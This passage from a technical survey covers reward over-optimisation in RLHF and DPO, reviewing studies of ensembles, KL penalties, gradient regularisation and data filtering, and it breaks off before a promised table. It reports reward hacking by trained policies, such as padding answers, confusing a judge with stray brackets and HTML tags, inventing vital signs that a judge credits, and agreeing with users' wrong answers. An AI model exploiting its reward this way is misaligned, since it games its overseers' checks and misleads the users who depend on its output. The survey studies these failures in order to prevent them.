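Their main explanation is that the relation between proxy and gold rewards changes outside the proxy's training data. Suppose the longer answer is better in every comparison the proxy was trained on, so the proxy learns that longer is always better. But when answers are much longer than those in the training data, extra length adds nothing or makes them worse. If true quality follows a parabola in length, and best-of-n increases average length in proportion to d, the gold reward has the shape of the fitted law. Many other errors could produce the same curve, so the fit alone does not identify the cause.

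### What heavy-tailed errors add

An error distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme errors, though rare, are far more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that when a policy is trained with a KL penalty, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the reward model's errors are light-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no better than the starting model.

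Suppose errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β is now the penalty weight. If the reward r is quality plus error, this factor is e^(q/β) × e^(e/β). The second part has the same average at every level of quality, so it cancels out when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The policy ends up with the same distribution of quality as if the reward model had been perfect, although it moves further from the starting policy.

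If the errors have heavy tails, the average of exp(e/β) is infinite and the argument fails. Suppose the chance of an error larger than z is 1/z². Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion responses. A policy that writes such responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average proxy reward by at least 1,000. Its divergence is about 0.02 nats, so even a penalty weight of 100 would subtract only 2 points. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a variance of 1, raising their average by 1,000 would take a divergence of at least 500,000 nats.

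Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found them consistent with light tails, though they caution that future sources of reward may have heavy tails. Heavy tails also cannot explain why a policy becomes worse than the model it started from. If errors are independent of quality, choosing high scores favours good responses at least slightly, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The gold reward can then fall back towards its starting level but not below it. A policy that falls below that level must be exploiting errors linked to low quality, such as credit for padding.

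### The KL penalty

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked only as early stopping. The gold reward depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and a larger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance. At any given distance, policies trained with a penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The researchers noted that this result might depend on their training settings.

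Later results suggest that the penalty can help even when training is stopped early. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 policy with 3 billion parameters to follow instructions. The policy won 44.2% of comparisons with reference responses without a penalty and 52.8% with a well-chosen one. Both runs used early stopping, so either the penalty helped in some other way or the stopping rule was imperfect.

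A penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation can also limit useful learning, because it discourages all changes equally, whether or not the reward model scores them correctly. This is why researchers look for remedies that respond to the reward model's errors.

All the experiments on remedies described below used another model or a known correct answer, rather than people, to judge the trained policies. A gold model can share errors with the proxy, especially if the two were trained similarly, and the measured gold reward then does not show some of the damage. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their method measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people want.

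### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. If they make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates should get lower scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores:

- The mean rule averages them.
- The worst-case rule takes the lowest.
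- The variance rule takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance, so it penalises responses on which the models disagree.

Suppose four reward models give a response 2 points and a fifth gives it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the worst case is −2. The variance is 2.56, so with λ = 0.5 the variance rule gives −0.08.

Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preferences. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. With best-of-n and proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance rules showed no over-optimisation with up to 12,500 samples, but the mean rule still over-optimised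 when the labels were noisy.

With PPO, the worst-case and variance rules for ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the final gold reward. Ensembles and the KL penalty therefore work better together than either does alone.

Scoring every response five times takes a lot of compute if the reward models are large. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* describes a method that needs less, using one network with three output layers that each produce a score. Optimising against it gave a gold reward similar to that from an ensemble of three separate models.

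### Errors that every member shares

An ensemble of reward models helps only if its members make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much reward models differ. They pre-trained T5 models from scratch at three sizes, with five random seeds per size, and fine-tuned each one five times on preference data, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

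The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. On summaries of Reddit posts, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pre-training runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pre-training run agreed more often and tended to overrate the same responses. Disagreement between the reward models also grew as a policy was trained against one of them.

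Ensembles whose members came from different pre-training runs worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, the kind Coste and colleagues used. Both kinds worked better than a single reward model. The evaluation used a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data.

Eisenstein and colleagues also had to fix a problem with combining scores from different reward models. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set a zero point for the scores, so it can differ between models and between prompts. If one model scores two responses 10 and 11, and another scores them 1 and −3, taking the lower score for each response ignores the first model. They added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls all the models towards the same zero point.

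Even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote very short ones, and policies trained for overall summary quality wrote overly long ones. Assistants trained to be helpful overused a formulaic answer format. All the reward models had learned these preferences from the same data, so none of them gave such outputs a low score.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much such shared errors matter. If J judges have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the error in their mean score is

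σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J).

With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6 and a hundred reduce it only to 0.505, so a hundred judges are about as good as two independent ones. The paper also proves that, if extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, the score of a response chosen from K candidates overstates its quality on average by at most the square root of 2 × variance × log K. For K = 100, this limit is 3.0 points with one judge, 2.4 with five and 2.2 with a hundred. Raising K from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the limit by only 1.4.

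Disagreement between the judges cannot reveal the part of the error they share, just as labels from annotators who all favour long answers cannot reveal that bias. Detecting it requires outside evidence. A stronger judge can provide some, but its own errors affect every estimate and look like an error shared by all the original judges. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend checking against two sources that are unlikely to make the same mistakes, such as a program that verifies answers and a separate judge model.

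### How pessimistic to be

The mean, worst-case and variance rules began as rules of thumb. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain, with a probability for each possible value, and imagine an adversary who can shift those probabilities towards low rewards. The adversary pays a cost of β for each nat of divergence from the original probabilities. The reward left after the adversary's best move is

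pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)).

A large β penalises the adversary's changes heavily, so the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest value, which gives the worst-case rule. If the uncertain rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the variance rule with λ = 1/(2β).

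The table applies the formula to the five scores in the earlier example (2, 2, 2, 2 and −2).

| β | Exact formula | Variance rule with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −11.6 |

At β = 0.1 the variance rule gives −11.6, far below the lowest score any model gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this problem but still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. They also calculate that a variance estimate from five models has a typical error of about 71%.

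Hahami and colleagues suggest using the weight of the KL penalty for β, so that λ needs no separate tuning. With the weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, λ would be 50, but they found that a λ of 0.5 worked best with best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues also allow a separate constant for the degree of pessimism, but this would need tuning. Their paper contains no experiments, so the formula shows what each rule assumes but not which one trains the best policy. It also doesn't help with errors that every ensemble member shares, because those do not appear as uncertainty.

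### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Other remedies use a single reward model and change how the policy is trained. Ackermann and colleagues' gradient regularisation, for example, steers training away from sharp peaks in the proxy reward.

1. A penalty on the size of the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely change its average score.
2. At a flat maximum, under some assumptions, similar responses from the policy rarely have very different scores.
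3. If true quality changes gradually between similar responses, a large jump in the proxy reward between them must be an error. A policy at a flat maximum therefore meets fewer of these errors.

The new objective is

maximise: J − γ × ‖∇J‖²,

where J is the policy's average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program computes the gradient, moves the parameters slightly in that direction, computes the gradient again and uses the difference. This raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds in one experiment, but generating the responses took 7.4 seconds, so the total cost hardly changed.

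The researchers first tested an indirect form of the idea, reference resets, which periodically replace the starting model in the KL penalty with the current policy. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained to summarise Reddit posts won 78.1% of comparisons with reference summaries, compared with 62.2% without them. Resets made no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. In theory, two rounds with a reset between them have the same optimum as one round with half the penalty weight. But no fixed weight matched the results with resets, which suggests the benefit comes from the path training takes. During each round, the gradient shrank after the reward had levelled off, and the proxy became more accurate on the policy's responses.

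They then tested the direct penalty on general instructions, without a KL penalty. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also supplied the preference labels, judged the responses against reference responses.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
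| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gains over the KL penalty are small for the two smaller models. Stronger evidence comes from school mathematics, where the researchers could check answers exactly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on rewards from an LLM judge of the same size, which was also given the correct answer. Without a penalty, accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In similar runs without a penalty, a smaller policy learned to confuse the judge with unnecessary brackets and HTML tags.

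The theory assumes that responses vary continuously and that one can measure the distance between them, which is hard to do for text. It also covers only sharp errors, and a reward model that adds a little to the score for every extra sentence may have no sharp peak to avoid. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could even favour broad regions of wrong scores, although they did not see this.

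Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, show that a sum of valid rewards can itself be a poor proxy. They rewarded a policy equally for a correct answer, the right format and a limited length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because short, well-formatted wrong answers were easy to produce. Their remedy keeps adjusting the weights in favour of rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. For Qwen3-4B, average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 55.9% before training, 37.5% after training with fixed weights and 60.7% with adjusted weights. However, format compliance was 94% with fixed weights and 70% with adjusted weights.

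### Discounting fragile judgements

In GRPO, a response's advantage is its score minus the average score of the group of responses to the same prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less probable, so an error in the sign pushes the policy the wrong way. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes trusting an advantage less if a small change to the reward model would reverse its sign.

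Their method, SignCert-PO, considers changes to the weights of the reward model's last layer. Let A be a response's advantage, h the list of numbers that represents the response inside the reward model, and h̄ the average of these lists over the group. Changing the weights by a total distance of ε changes A by at most ε × ‖h − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

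The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but the first is at a distance of 1 from the group's average and the second at a distance of 5. Their values of Δ are 0.5 and 0.1. With ε = 0.2, the first advantage shrinks to 0.3 and the second becomes −0.5. The second response scored well because it was unusual, so training makes it less probable. The researchers intend such reversals to be common, and in one set of experiments they set ε so that 40% of the responses in each batch had their advantages reversed.

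The table shows how often policies beat human-written reference responses. A public reward model with 8 billion parameters judged the smaller policies (Pythia 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B), and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the larger ones. The ensemble used the variance rule.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary GRPO variant | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
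| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than they were before training. Reward errors independent of quality could not have caused this. SignCert-PO prevented the decline, and it helped most where ordinary training did badly. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO made no difference, while another remedy, BSPO, did much better at 78.3%.

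The ensemble's poor results contrast with those of Coste and colleagues. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, which probably explains part of the difference. However, larger reward models did not help the Pythia 1B policy either.

For Pythia 1B, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50% during ordinary training but stayed around 60% with SignCert-PO. Even stopping ordinary training at its best point would have given a lower gold reward than SignCert-PO. SignCert-PO still needed a strong enough KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed with or without the method when the penalty weight was 0.001. The researchers chose every method's settings by the gold judge's win rate, so a developer without a gold judge would find it harder to choose them well.

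### Finding the errors before optimising

A developer can also correct the reward before training begins. This requires labels on responses that the judge overrates, which may be very rare in the starting policy's output. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling to find them. Unlike repeatedly retraining the reward model on new responses, this method needs only one round of labels.

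The method is based on the highest probability that each possible response could reach if a developer optimised the policy against a reward close to the current judge. These maximum probabilities, scaled to add up to 1, form the envelope. In practice, the developer trains a trial policy against the judge, samples from it and discards some of the samples. The developer is more likely to keep responses that the trial policy rarely produces. This matters because the trial policy may concentrate on the judge's worst error, and correcting only that error would leave the others for the next policy to exploit.

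In the first experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a Qwen3-8B judge scored how complete they were. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, even if Qwen3-4B had made them up. Only 1.6% of the starting policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, so a random sample of eight would include no such notes 88% of the time. The researchers took eight notes from either the starting policy or the envelope, and a language model used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the policy with DPO against each revised judge.

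| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Completeness improved in both cases. Training with envelope samples avoided the harm but barely raised overall quality. GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than physicians, provided the labels and the final quality scores, so its errors could have affected both.

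In the second experiment, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered factual questions with known answers after the user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimisation against this judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the starting policy's answers, the error rate after optimisation was still above 33%, because nearly all the labels fell on correct answers that needed no correction. With 256 labels on envelope samples, the error rate was 2.1%.

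This second test was simpler than real training because the model could choose only between the correct answer and the user's, and the researchers calculated the optimised policy exactly instead of training it. The theory behind the method also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's, which a developer usually cannot check. If the judge is badly wrong about a whole class of responses, the envelope may not give those responses enough probability for the error to show up in the labels.

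## How direct preference optimisation overfits a fixed dataset

A policy trained with DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. The implicit score is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, so an error in fitting the labels directly changes its behaviour. Ordinary DPO also never samples from the policy during training, so the loss depends only on responses already in the dataset.

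### When one label counts as certainty

For a prompt with chosen response a and rejected response b, let

h = log(π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)) − log(π(b | x) / π₀(b | x)).

Here h is how far training has raised the log-odds of a over b, in nats. The implicit score gap is βh, and the DPO loss is −log σ(βh). If the pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as h grows, so the best value of h is infinite and the best policy never writes b. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this is true for every β, so the KL penalty that β is supposed to control has no effect on the optimum.

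The true preference may be much weaker than the label suggests. If 80% of annotators prefer a and the pair has many labels, the loss is lowest at βh = 1.39, so the best h is 1.39 nats with β = 1 and 13.9 nats with β = 0.1. With only three labels, there is a 51% chance that all three favour a, in which case the best h is infinite. In many preference datasets, each rejected response appears in only one pair, so the argument applies to nearly all rejected responses.

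Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in a toy problem with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair. The first response won both its comparisons, and the model trained with DPO ended up producing it every time, whatever the penalty weight.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that RLHF is more robust because reward models in practice underfit labels that always favour one response. If reward model training stops when the preferred response scores 3 points above the other, the gap is finite, and the KL penalty, whose strength is β, can still limit how far the policy moves. A policy that started at 50% for each response would write the rejected one 5% of the time with β = 1 and 43% of the time with β = 10. A developer can stop DPO early too, but this stops the fitting of the labels and the movement of the policy at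 the same time.

The argument describes the end point of training, which a language model rarely reaches. When βh reaches 3, the push towards a wider gap has fallen to less than a tenth of its initial strength. At that point h is 3 nats if β = 1 and 30 nats if β = 0.1, so β does restrain the policy in a short run.

### A finite target for the gap

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with

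IPO loss = (h − 1/(2β))².

The IPO loss is lowest at a finite value of h, and a larger β brings that value closer to zero. Suppose a policy starts at 50% for each of two responses, a and b, and annotators always prefer a. With IPO, the best policy writes response a 51% of the time if β = 10, 62% if β = 1 and 99.3% if β = 0.1. With DPO, it writes response a 100% of the time in all three cases. If a share p of the labels favours a, the best h under IPO is (2p − 1)/(2β). For the 80% preference and β = 0.1, this gives 3 nats, compared with 13.9 under DPO.

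The drawback of IPO is that it treats clear and doubtful preferences more alike. Once h passes the target, the loss pushes it back down, even if a is correct and b is dangerous. IPO also changes what the policy maximises, from the Bradley-Terry reward to the chance of beating a response drawn from a fixed distribution. Under IPO, raising that chance from 50% to 60% counts as much as raising it from 89% to 99%, whereas in Bradley-Terry scores the first improvement is 0.4 points and the second is 2.5. The original paper tested IPO only on problems with three or four possible responses, though later studies have applied it to language models.

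### How the chosen response can lose probability

Both losses depend on the model only through the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so training can lower either loss while making the chosen response less likely. If the chosen response becomes 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely, h rises by 4.6 nats.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, calculate what one small DPO update does. Let g(a) be the gradient of log π(a | x), meaning the direction in which changing the parameters raises a's probability fastest, and define g(b) in the same way. Apart from a common positive factor, the changes are

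change in log π(a | x) = ‖g(a)‖² − g(a) · g(b)

change in log π(b | x) = g(a) · g(b) − ‖g(b)‖².

The update pushes the probability of the preferred response a up and that of the rejected response b down, but if the model represents them similarly, pushing b down also pushes a down. Let g(a) and g(b) be the gradients of log π(a | x) and log π(b | x), and suppose g(a) has length 1, g(b) has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Then g(a) · g(b) is 1.6, so log π(a | x) changes by −0.6 and log π(b | x) by −2.4. The gap grows by 1.8 although both responses become less likely.

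Jian and colleagues also claim that the rejected response always loses more probability than the chosen one. Their formula supports this for log-probabilities but not for probabilities. In the example, if a starts at 50% and b at 1%, a loses about 12 times as many percentage points as b, and other responses gain almost all of them.

Even when DPO appears to work, responses outside the training pairs can also become more likely. Jian and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for 11 × 12 and trained it to prefer five correct responses to five incorrect ones. The correct responses became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the model's most probable response, which was in neither group, also became more likely.

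Whether a fall in the chosen response's probability is harmful depends on which responses become more likely instead. Developers often fine-tune the starting model on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses likely, so almost any later change to the model lowers their probability. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that summary quality at first improved as this probability fell, and declined only after it had fallen further.

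### Training on refusals that reduced refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for the fall in the chosen response's probability. They call it benign if equally good responses gain probability and catastrophic if much worse ones do. To rule out complicated causes, they trained models with DPO on one prompt at a time. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The table shows the chosen token's probability before DPO and at its lowest point during training, averaged over ten runs.

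| Model | Chosen token | Rejected token | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% → 3% | other spellings of "yes" |

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, and it scores each next token by taking the dot product of that list and its hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's list minus the rejected token's list. Suppose each list has two numbers, one for negation and one for emphasis, with No at (1, 0), Never at (1.5, 1) and Yes at (−1, 0). If No is chosen and Never is rejected, the difference is (−0.5, −1). Moving the hidden state by that amount lowers the score of Never by 1.75 and of No by 0.5, and raises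 the score of Yes by 0.5. The model learns to prefer No to Never, as intended, but moving away from a strong negative also makes it favour Yes more.

The researchers then tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. A refusal ranked above a response that complied. If both responses refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals on over 70% of prompts.

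After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two compliant responses, was enough to cause the drop.

Most pairs in the data compared two responses of the same type, which is unusual. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may be benign there. The result is still a serious warning for developers who want to make a fairly safe model safer, because such a model will produce many pairs of refusals. The models wrote the training responses themselves, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the failure.

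### Keeping the chosen response likely

The simplest remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen response:

new loss = DPO loss − λ log π(a | x).

In the example with g(a) and g(b), the chosen response stops losing probability once the extra term's push on it is 0.6 times as strong as DPO's. Razin and colleagues found that the term prevented the drop in refusals. But it also trains the policy to imitate every chosen response, including poor ones that were only better than something worse.

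Filtering removes the pairs that cause the problem. For a response y, let H(y) be the sum of the model's hidden states at each position in the response. Razin and colleagues score a pair by

H(a) · H(b) − ‖H(a)‖².

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. On two general preference datasets, the researchers trained models on 512-pair subsets that differed in score. The probability of the chosen responses fell more when scores were higher, and rose when they were lowest. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall, so removing pairs with nearly identical wording would probably miss many of the harmful ones.

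Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates more than the added loss term did. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell beyond that. The filter therefore discards most of the data, including comparisons that show which of two refusals is better. Training on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many models caused neither displacement nor a drop in refusals, so collecting pairs whose responses are more distinct is an alternative to filtering.

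Jian and colleagues combine imitation and DPO in a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. They split the parameters into the model's original weights and a small set of added weights called adapters. Training repeats three steps.

1. A copy of the original weights takes several steps of supervised fine-tuning, which estimates the lowest imitation loss available with the current adapters.
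2. The method adds to the DPO loss a penalty for any excess over that imitation loss. It also penalises pairs for which g(b) is longer than g(a), since the chosen response can lose probability only if g(b) is the longer of the two.
3. It updates both sets of weights to lower the total.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
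| None beyond the original instruction-tuned model | 36.3% | 5.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 35.4% | 49.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then the bilevel method | 49.3% | 54.4% |

The Qwen model lost all the benefit of fine-tuning after plain DPO. The table does not show how much the bilevel structure improves on only adding an imitation loss, and both models are very small.

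### Quality peaks within one pass through the data

To measure over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used seven values of β and three losses: DPO, IPO and SLiC. The SLiC loss stops falling once the gap reaches a fixed margin. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and its preferences replaced the gold reward.

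With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. When β was small enough to let the policy move far, quality usually peaked after the first 25% of the data. The policy had not yet been trained on any pair twice, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

IPO moved the policy less than DPO at the same β and over-optimised less, as expected from its design. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had earlier used separate reward models and found that a larger reward model helped but a larger policy made almost no difference. The two results could be consistent because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model.

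The formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to reinforcement learning also described these runs, with the win rate as the gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the divergence, which had described best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. The rise and fall therefore has a similar shape in all these methods, but this doesn't show that it has the same cause.

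Developers have to sample responses and judge them during training to decide when to stop, because neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit scores was a useful guide. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between accuracy at ranking pairs and the quality of the summaries. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation, though the implicit scores of smaller models depended more heavily on length.

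The researchers suggest that over-optimisation occurs because the preference pairs don't determine most of the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the dataset has two labels, one ranking the first response above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. If the starting policy produces all three equally often, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two have equal probability. A policy that produces each of them 0.5% of the time and the third 99% of the time therefore has the same loss as the starting policy, although nobody has judged the third response.

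In RLHF, the reward model has no information about the third response either. But if it happens to score all three equally, the KL penalty keeps the policy where it started, because raising the third response's probability to 99% would add 1.04 nats of KL divergence. The DPO loss has no such penalty, because it uses the starting policy's probabilities only for the responses in the pairs. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, training with each of the three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

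### Preferences that the policy cannot express

DPO can also fail with unlimited, correct labels. Its derivation assumes that the policy can represent any set of probabilities, but a language model has far fewer parameters than possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest fit among the implicit scores that the policy can express. "Misspecified" means that the true scores are not among them. The closest fit depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

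One example has three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and writes the responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, with equal probabilities and an average reward of 2. Raising A's probability relative to C's requires raising θ, which lowers the probability of B, the best response.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. With β = 1, DPO sets θ close to 1. The policy then writes A 67% of the time and B 9%, and its average reward falls to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model and the same policy would set θ close to −1. The policy would then write B 66% of the time, and its average reward would rise to 2.42. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction whenever A–C comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the other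 two kinds.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds adjustable numbers to the implicit scores during training. It restricts these numbers to differences that would not change the RLHF policy when β is large. In the example, the added numbers can account for A and B both being better than C, so the policy only has to learn that B is better than A. The paper reports that AuxDPO agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did. The theory describes policies that stay close to their starting point, so it is less certain to hold when β is small.

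### Comparisons with RLHF

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. It finds that RLHF does better when the policy is limited, but DPO can do better when the reward model is limited.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the best policy | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
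| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win, or they tie if both models have matching limits |

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and its largest policy had 175 billion. Shi and colleagues cite this mismatch as a case where RLHF and DPO should not be expected to perform equally. When the reward model and policy have matching limits, DPO trained on newly labelled samples from the policy can outperform both RLHF and DPO trained on a fixed dataset. When only the policy is limited, RLHF keeps its advantage even if DPO uses new samples.

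RLHF can also have an advantage over DPO when data is limited. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. After n comparisons, DPO's error is at least proportional to d/n, while a reward model can reduce its error to about k log d / n. For d = 4,096 and k = 10, the reward model's error can be about 50 times smaller, ignoring constants. However, this requires a fitting method that favours solutions with few features, which the standard Bradley-Terry loss does not do.

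Neither result shows which method will perform better on a real dataset. In the film-review experiment by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, ordinary DPO did better than a reward model followed by PPO, but the experiment used a small policy and a simulated reward, so it is weak evidence about large assistants.

Developers can also use DPO for only part of the training, as Olmo 3's developers did. Half of their preference pairs compare a large model's response with a small model's. The responses in such a pair probably differ more clearly than two refusals from the same model, which should reduce the risk of displacement.

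## When the model's answers no longer resemble the labelled ones

Annotators mostly judge responses that a model wrote before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then changes what the model writes, so the reward model has to score responses increasingly unlike those it was trained on. Training itself causes this distribution shift, which would occur even if users' requests never changed.

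Small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 5% more probable, the whole response becomes about 130 times as probable. A response that the starting policy wrote once in 1,000 attempts would then appear about 13% of the time, even though it was originally too rare for annotators to have judged many like it.

### Why more of the old data does not help

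*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) argues that if reward models cannot represent human judgement exactly, even unlimited comparisons from the starting policy can give the wrong one. The best fit then depends on which comparisons are most common in the data, as it does with DPO when the policy cannot express the true scores.

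Suppose responses are short, medium or long, with true scores of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each step in length, so it cannot represent these scores. The table shows the best fit to unlimited comparisons from two policies.

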